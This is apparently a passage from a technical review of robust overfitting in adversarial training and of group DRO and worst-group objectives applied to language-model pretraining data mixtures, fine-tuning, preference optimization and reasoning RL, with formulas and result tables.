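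This study is small and was done by people who knew the subject, but it supports the label-noise explanation. Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that attacks during training create invalid images. Their results distinguish robust overfitting from the wider difficulty of robust classification. Their formula describes networks that see almost every image only once and so have little chance to overfit through repetition, yet it predicts errors on about 10% of attacked test images, however large the network and dataset become.

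Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call training on generated data arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. In addition to using generated data, they train the classifier's internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model. This raised robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 54.3% to 56.4% on ImageNet with perturbations limited to 4/255.

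*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 among 98 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench is 75.3%. That model's ordinary accuracy is 93.6%, about 6 points below the best ordinary classifier. Even without overfitting, adversarial training still lowers average accuracy.

### Overfitting without noise

Robust overfitting can occur without noisy images or wrong labels. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, proved this for linear models with more parameters than examples.

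In their regression problem, the inputs are normally distributed and the label is exactly $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle$, where the true rule $\theta^*$ has length 1. The attacker may add any perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$ that is perpendicular to $\theta^*$, so the correct answer never changes. Let $p$ be the model's error along the true direction, and let $q$ be the length of the part of its parameters perpendicular to that direction. The attack can change the prediction by up to $\epsilon q$, and averaging the squared error over new inputs gives

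$$R_\epsilon=p^2+(1+\epsilon^2)\,q^2+\epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}}\;q\sqrt{p^2+q^2}.$$

Without an attack, the error is $p^2+q^2$. An attack gives more weight to the perpendicular part, $q$. An L2 penalty shrinks all the parameters, which increases $p$ but decreases $q$. This raises the ordinary error but can lower the robust error.

The table applies their formulas with $\epsilon=0.4$, in the limit of many examples and parameters. A penalty of zero means the smallest parameters that fit every example.

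| Parameters per example | L2 penalty | $p$ | $q$ | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

With four parameters per example, a model that fits all the data has a larger error than one that always predicts zero, which would have an error of 1. The models in this part of the theory train on unperturbed data. In linear regression, training on ordinary perturbations would prevent the model from fitting the data, and training only on perturbations perpendicular to $\theta^*$ would reveal the true rule.

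Classification is closer to the neural-network experiments because a linear classifier can fit the perturbed examples. Without a penalty, adversarial training then approaches the max-margin classifier for the perturbed data. Donhauser and colleagues derived exact limits for the error of adversarial training, evaluated them numerically, and found that a penalty lowers the error. Early stopping also lowered it in simulations. The improvement persisted when they allowed only perturbations that could not change the true class.

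A max-margin classifier may be less robust than a penalized one because of how it spreads its weights. In the data studied, one input feature determines the label, but the max-margin classifier also puts small weights on many irrelevant features to keep every training example away from the boundary. An attacker can change all those features at once, and the small effects add up. A penalized classifier needs a large margin only on average, so it can rely more on the relevant feature. In one experiment, even flipping some training labels improved robust accuracy by making a perfect fit impossible, though a tuned penalty still worked better.

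The theorems cover linear models with particular data distributions. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that earlier theory of this kind does not rule out more robust solutions that also fit the data. After removing ambiguous images, Donhauser and colleagues also found that early stopping helped small neural networks distinguish handwritten 1s from 3s, but they had no proof for neural networks.

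### Differences from worst-group training

Robust overfitting resembles the failure of group DRO in that average accuracy can be good despite a large generalization gap in the worst case. The decline can also be similar in size. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 8.2 points between the best epoch and the end of training, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 9.1 points between the first epoch and the last.

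The mechanisms differ because zero ordinary loss implies zero loss on every group but not zero adversarial loss. In a linear classifier, an attack can lower an example's score by

$$\epsilon\sum_j|\theta_j| .$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If every weight in a linear classifier has a size of 0.05, an attack that changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 can lower the score by about 4.8. For an example with a score of 4, this raises the logistic loss from 0.02 to about 1.2. The worst-group loss is at most a fixed multiple of the average loss, about 86 for Waterbirds, but no such multiple limits the adversarial loss.

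Networks that fit all the ordinary training data can still differ in adversarial loss, unless they also fit the perturbed images. The network that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained without generated data came close to fitting both. Its training loss was near zero, and its robust accuracy was nearly 60 percentage points higher on the training data than on the test data.

Even so, robust overfitting starts while there is still plenty of training loss to reduce, so a lack of remaining loss cannot explain it. In the ResNet18 run from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, when robust training accuracy was only about 60%. Reducing the loss further made the network worse on new images, and after 200 epochs robust accuracy was 84% on the training data and 43% on the test data. Group DRO can also decline before it has fitted all the training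 data, but it eventually becomes similar to ERM, and nothing equivalent happens in adversarial training.

Memorization also does harm differently in the two settings. In Sagawa and colleagues' linear model of groups, the memorized noise is almost harmless, and the errors come from reliance on the spurious feature. Under adversarial attack, the memorized noise is a weakness because the attacker can perturb an image in the directions of that noise. Adversarial training can therefore overfit without any spurious attribute or small group.

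These differences help explain why the same change can have different effects.

| Change | Adversarial training | Training with known groups |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | large gain | large gain |
| Strong L2 penalty | less effective than early stopping | large gain on images, none on MultiNLI |
| Larger network | lower robust error, but still overfits | can remove the benefit of reweighting |
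| More data | generated images nearly remove overfitting | mainly helps if it includes more minority examples |
| Discarding majority data | no equivalent, as there is no majority group | often a large gain |

Rice and colleagues varied the width of a Wide ResNet and found that the widest networks had the lowest robust error, both at their best epoch and at the end of training. As width increased, robust error rose over an intermediate range before falling again. Overall, more capacity reduced robust error, while longer training increased it.

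### Remedies that could work for both

Weight perturbation is a promising remedy to transfer. A group version would minimize

$$\max_{v}\ \max_g\ \hat L_g(\theta+v),$$

with the same limit on $v$. Two networks can both have zero loss on every group and still differ in how much this loss rises when their parameters change. The objective could therefore favor one fitted network over another, which ordinary group DRO cannot do. Nanfack and Belilovsky's finding that removing a few neurons changes predictions for blond men suggests that memorized minority examples are often fragile in this way. But the results in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* are for accuracy over whole test sets, so they do not show whether small groups would benefit.

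The hierarchical method for shifts within groups is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's features instead of pixels. Its small gain over group DRO on the original CelebA data suggests that protection against perturbations does not remove the need for more minority examples.

Generated images could supply those examples, but a diffusion model trained on Waterbirds would probably reproduce the dataset's imbalance. It would have to be steered toward the rare combinations, which it would have to learn from very few examples. Image quality would probably matter too, since poor images reduced robust accuracy. The earlier results with counterfactual knowledge distillation are somewhat encouraging, though that method relied on a teacher trained on balanced data.

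Diffusion models can also act as classifiers. They add noise to an image, remove it once for each possible class, and choose the class whose result is closest to the original. Huang and colleagues cite work in which such classifiers resisted adversarial attacks and spurious correlations without a balanced dataset. Repeated denoising makes these classifiers slow, especially with many classes. They avoid the usual classification loss, so their success does not show that adversarial training or group DRO can be repaired in the same way.

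## Worst-group objectives in training large language models

All networks with zero training loss on every group have the same group DRO loss. Large language models have far more parameters than the image classifiers in the earlier experiments, yet their training loss often stays well above zero. Whether worst-group training can make a difference depends more on the stage of training than on the number of parameters.

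In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, most of which it sees once or a few times. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples, often over several passes. In later stages, the model may learn from people's choices between two answers or from rewards for correct solutions.

### Pretraining on several kinds of text

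A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. On new text from group $g$, the average loss is

$$L_g(\theta)=H_g+\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The entropy $H_g$ measures how unpredictable the group's text is even to a perfect model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse the model predicts that text than a perfect model would. During a first pass through the data, every batch is new text, so the training loss estimates the sum of these two terms. The generalization gap is then close to zero, and no group's loss can go to zero.

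Entropy causes a different problem, because group DRO would put most of its weight on the least predictable text, even if the model could hardly improve on it. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) therefore subtracted an estimate of each group's entropy from that group's loss. They trained small language models on a mixture of Yelp reviews and news and measured their perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. Perplexity on new reviews was 32 for a model trained only on reviews and 43 for one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news.

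Their method, topic CVaR (conditional value at risk), automatically sorts sentences into ten topics and trains on the worst mixture in which no topic counts for more than $1/\alpha$ times its share of the data. Suppose $\alpha=0.2$ and there are three topics, which make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data, in order from highest to lowest excess loss. The first topic gets a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, the second gets the remaining 0.5, and the third gets nothing.

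On the mixture with 10% reviews, this lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ERM. The entropy estimates came from a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. Without these estimates, training focused almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict. Perplexity rose above 80 when topics were not used, because the worst sentences were often garbled ones that no real test set would contain.

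Training passed over this mixture about three times (30,000 batches of 500 sentences, drawn from 5 million). Stopping ERM at its best validation perplexity on reviews barely helped, so overfitting was not the main cause of its poor result. More likely, the model had to divide its capacity between reviews and news, a situation in which group weights still affect what the model learns.

### Choosing a data mixture with a small model

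Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose the training data for a larger model. Their groups are the sources of the text, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture of the sources.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO. Its excess loss on a token is its own loss minus the reference model's loss, or zero if the difference is negative. The weights of the sources follow the usual group DRO update, based on each source's average excess loss in the batch.
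3. Average the weights over the whole run, and train the large model in the ordinary way on text sampled in these proportions.

Xie and colleagues tested this on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. With reference and proxy models of 280 million parameters, the share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while that of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mixture had lower perplexity on all 22 sources than one trained on The Pile's default mixture, including those whose shares had shrunk. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher, and it reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed for the large one.

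The table gives the loss per token on held-out text. The last column counts the sources on which a model had a lower loss than the baseline of the same size.

| Model | Worst source | Average of sources | Sources improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million parameters, default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 | |
| 280 million, group DRO proxy | 2.33 | 2.27 | 19 |
| 280 million, new mixture | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 |
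| 1 billion, default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 | |
| 1 billion, group DRO proxy | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 |
| 1 billion, new mixture | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 |
| 8 billion, default mixture | 1.71 | 1.64 | |
| 8 billion, mixture from the 280 million proxy | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 |

The larger group DRO model did worse than its baseline on every source. Interpolation is an unlikely explanation, since even the best model's loss is far from zero and interpolation would make group DRO perform like ordinary training, not worse. Xie and colleagues suspect that the cause is the difference between weighting losses and sampling text. The proxy draws equally from all 22 sources, so a batch of 512 passages contains about 23 from general web pages. If these carry 61% of the weight, as they did on average in the smaller proxy, each update depends heavily on those few passages. The large model avoids this problem because 61%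 of its passages are web pages.

Equal sampling also repeats small sources more often. Enron emails make up 0.3% of the default mixture but 4.5% of the text the proxy sees. The proxy may therefore see small sources often enough to start memorizing them, even though it sees most web pages at most once.

### Later tests of data mixing

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared DoReMi and other mixing methods with sampling equally from each source. The researchers trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, another public text collection. No existing method consistently had lower average perplexity than equal sampling, and some results were up to 6.9 points worse. Chen and colleagues trace this to how the methods estimate the effect of one source on another. DoReMi's weight update in effect assumes that training on a source helps only with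 that source, although books may also help a model predict encyclopedia articles.

This is consistent with the gains on The Pile, where DoReMi was compared with a mixture chosen by hand. On a second dataset, with eight sources, Xie and colleagues used equal sampling as the baseline. The first round of DoReMi only matched that baseline's accuracy on the question-answering and completion tasks. A second round, with a reference model trained on the first round's mixture, did about as well as proportions tuned on those tasks. Chen and colleagues also measured average perplexity, while DoReMi aims to reduce the worst excess loss.

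The mixture also depends on how long the proxy trains. In *Chameleon* (2025), DoReMi gave arXiv 25% of the mixture after 1,000 proxy steps, 9.5% after 5,000 and 5.7% after 10,000. Proxy size also affected the mixture, with the 1-billion-parameter proxy favoring a different collection of web pages from the smaller one. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) likewise lists DoReMi's weights as unstable, and proposes learning a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single set. *GRAPE* (2025) applies group DRO to the tasks the model should learn rather than to the sources, prioritizing tasks on which progress lags.

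*TANDEM* (2026) explains why equal sampling is hard to beat when text is plentiful. If each source's training loss equals its held-out loss, training with equal weights minimizes the average held-out loss over the sources, so no other mixture can lower it. This result concerns only the average, and the worst source could still benefit from a larger weight.

The paper argues that mixing matters more when some sources are small or when training repeats the data, because this creates a generalization gap. Training loss is a poor guide to choosing weights in these conditions, because groups can still differ on held-out examples after their training losses have become equal. *TANDEM* therefore compares a model trained only on the training data with a copy that also learns from held-out data, and increases the share of sources where the extra data helps most.

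### Fine-tuning over several passes

Fine-tuning is closer to the image experiments. A large network can fit every training example when the answer is a short label, as in MultiNLI. When BERT was trained on MultiNLI until it did so, it lost most of its worst-group gain from group DRO. This remains the clearest evidence of the failure in a language model, although BERT is much smaller than current models and classifies text instead of generating it.

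Results with newer models are mixed. *STaR-DRO* compares group DRO with ordinary fine-tuning for labeling messages between patients and clinicians. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels found. Group DRO raised the scores of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 80.0 for the main labels and 68.7 for the more detailed ones. It lowered the scores of three smaller Llama models by an average of 1.9 and 1.6 points, respectively.

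The paper attributes group DRO's failures to noisy weight updates and to spreading weight over all groups, which leaves less for the persistently hard ones. If spare capacity were the main obstacle, the largest model should have benefited least. The paper's version of group DRO smooths the group losses over time and can give easy groups a weight of zero. F1 scores don't show whether any of these models had fitted its training examples, so the comparison tests group DRO as a practical method but does not settle whether interpolation causes its failures.

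*Not Safe for All* (2026) describes how developers can also apply group DRO to safety filters that block harmful requests to image generators. It uses 12 groups, one for each combination of dialect and toxicity label. Every batch draws equally from the groups, and a moving average smooths their losses. The design omits the group-size adjustment that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds. If a dialect has few examples, the filter could memorize them, as the image classifiers did with small groups.

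### Limiting the rank of an update

One possible remedy is to restrict how much fine-tuning can change. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) start from a classifier trained with ERM and correct it using held-out examples. An example gets more weight if the classifier gave its true label a low probability. They find the $k$ directions in which the weighted features vary most, and let the correction use only those directions:

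$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+A^\top V_k^\top e(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ contains the original class scores, $e(x)$ the features, and $V_k$ the chosen directions. Training adjusts only the matrix $A$, which has one row per direction and one column per class. With ten directions and two classes, $A$ has 20 parameters, compared with 4,096 in the last layer of a ResNet50. So few parameters usually cannot fit every held-out example separately, so some loss remains for the weights to multiply.

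Without group labels, the method had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. On MIMIC-IV, which contains hospital records, it improved on ERM by 6.1 points. The datasets include MultiNLI and CivilComments, with BERT as the classifier. However, the method does not use group DRO, and the experiments do not adapt a generative language model.

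The results support limited corrections on held-out data, but they do not show that every low-rank update prevents memorization. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models, changes each selected weight matrix by a low-rank amount. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 change has 65,536 adjustable parameters, and a large model has many such matrices. This is probably enough to fit a few thousand short answers. To keep the group losses above zero, the rank limit would have to be far tighter or the dataset much larger.

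### Learning from people's preferences

Groups of people can prefer different answers to the same question. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied group DRO to training on such preferences. They built on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without first training a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, let

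$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The fractions compare the model's probability for an answer with that of a fixed reference model. DPO minimizes $\log(1+e^{-\beta h})$, where $\beta$ is a constant. The group version averages this loss within each group and minimizes the largest average.

How close the losses can get to zero depends on how much the prompt reveals about the group. Suppose that 80% of the data come from a group that prefers answer A to B, the rest come from a group with the opposite preference, and the prompt does not identify the group. No model, however large, can satisfy both groups. Ordinary DPO ends with a loss of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. The group version treats the two answers equally, so both groups have a loss of 0.69. If the prompt identifies the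 group, a large model can learn both preferences and bring both losses close to zero.

Ramesh and colleagues did name the group. They used survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The preferred answer was the most popular one in that country, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, using identity preference optimization (IPO). IPO replaces the DPO loss with $(h-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, which reaches zero at a finite value of $h$, 50 in their setting. The DPO and IPO losses thus resemble the logistic and squared losses, respectively, in the equivalence theorems.

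Over five runs, the group version had a lower loss and higher accuracy on its worst country than ordinary IPO, and its results varied less between countries. It gave more weight to the two countries on which the model did worst before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these are Egypt and Japan, which have more data than India and China. The benefit would then have come more from adjusting for difficulty than for group size, as it did on MultiNLI.

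Both methods cut the learning rate by a factor of ten whenever validation loss had not improved for 4,000 iterations, and the group version used the worst country's loss for this decision. The experiment therefore tested worst-group training with careful use of validation data. It did not deliberately continue training until the model had fitted every pair, so it does not show how the method behaves after interpolation.

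Their simulations also show that even a held-out loss may not measure what the groups need. They trained a four-parameter model on 300 preference pairs from two groups. Group DPO and group IPO had clearly lower worst-group validation loss than fixed weights when one group was harder to learn, but only a small advantage or none when the groups differed only in size. In two variants, group IPO had lower worst-group validation loss than ordinary IPO but led to worse choices, judged by the simulation's true rewards.

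Other work applies similar ideas to reward models, which score answers so that a language model can later be trained on those scores with reinforcement learning. Ramesh and colleagues cite one approach that weights losses on helpfulness and harmlessness differently, and another that learns separate reward functions for different groups of people and then trains for the worst-off group. A reward model can also overfit a small group's comparisons, and reinforcement learning would then train the language model to maximize inaccurate scores.

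### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,100 mathematics problems. They divided the problems into ten groups by ranges of pass@8, the chance that at least one of the model's eight answers is correct. A problem changes groups as the model improves.

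Their baseline, group relative policy optimization, uses the word "group" for several answers to one problem. It generates four answers and gives each a reward $r_j$ of 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. The strength with which training encourages or discourages an answer, its advantage, is

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean of the four rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the four rewards}}.$$

The first of their two methods multiplies these advantages by a weight for the problem's group. The second varies the number of answers generated per problem, keeping the average at four. The table gives average pass@8 on the test problems, in percent.

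| Model | Baseline | Group weights | Varying number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

In a smaller test on the MATH dataset, the baseline solved 33.9% of problems in its worst group with a single attempt. A version of group DRO based on problem classes reached 37.7%, and the new weighting method reached 39.6%.

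These results come from the best checkpoint of each main run, so they do not show whether the advantage lasts. The paper's settings allow for 1,000 steps, but its last training snapshots were taken between steps 366 and 605. At its last snapshot, the smallest model still had about 45% of the training problems in the lowest group (pass@8 below 10%). The largest model had almost none in that group and most in the top two. It was therefore much closer to solving its training set, the point at which the advantage would be most likely to be lost.

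Weights can lose their effect here in two ways. If all four answers are correct, every advantage is zero, and multiplying by a weight changes nothing. The same happens if all four are wrong. For a problem with a pass@8 of 10%, the chance that at least one of four independent answers is correct is

$$1-0.9^{4/8}\approx0.05 .$$

The hardest problems thus provide a reward signal at most about 5% of the time, however heavily they are weighted. With 12 answers, the chance rises to about 15%. Generating more answers can help where weighting cannot, much as collecting new minority examples helps an image classifier.

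The group loss in this method is also the negative of the reinforcement-learning objective, plus a small penalty for moving away from the original model, rather than the error rate. A problem's four advantages add up to zero, so this loss starts near zero for both easy and hard problems and becomes informative only as the model moves away from the version that generated the answers. In the experiments, the weights at first favored problems the model was beginning to solve over those it almost never solved. The gains are evidence for concentrating on problems at the edge of a model's ability, and only indirectly for minimizing the worst group's loss.

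### New inputs and undefined groups

A low training loss in every group is not evidence that a model will behave well on new inputs from those groups. Developers need to test the version they will release on held-out examples from each group. If the training data repeat, the held-out examples should not be close copies of the training examples. When pretraining uses mostly new text, the training loss is more informative, but only about text like that in the training sources. It does not measure harmful answers or performance under deliberate attack, which adversarial training addresses separately.

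Group DRO gives no such protection to groups that nobody defined. Suppose there are two groups and a developer defines only the second, so group DRO minimizes that group's loss alone. Unless ERM already minimizes that loss, group DRO finds a model with a lower loss on the second group. That model must have a higher loss on the first group than ERM does, because otherwise its average loss would be lower than ERM's, which is the minimum.

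Gourabathina and colleagues prove a version for any number of groups. They show that there is always at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups or some group DRO solution is worse than ERM for the omitted group. An omitted group can still improve along with a protected one if the two share enough features, as happened on CelebA when lipstick labels stood in for gender.

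Broad groups can hide such omissions. DoReMi's 22 groups are sources of text, so lower perplexity on web pages does not show that the model improved for speakers of a particular dialect. Testing with general noise may not reveal the problem either, because *Not Safe for All* found that dialects and typing errors affect safety filters differently. Defining more groups helps only if each has enough examples.
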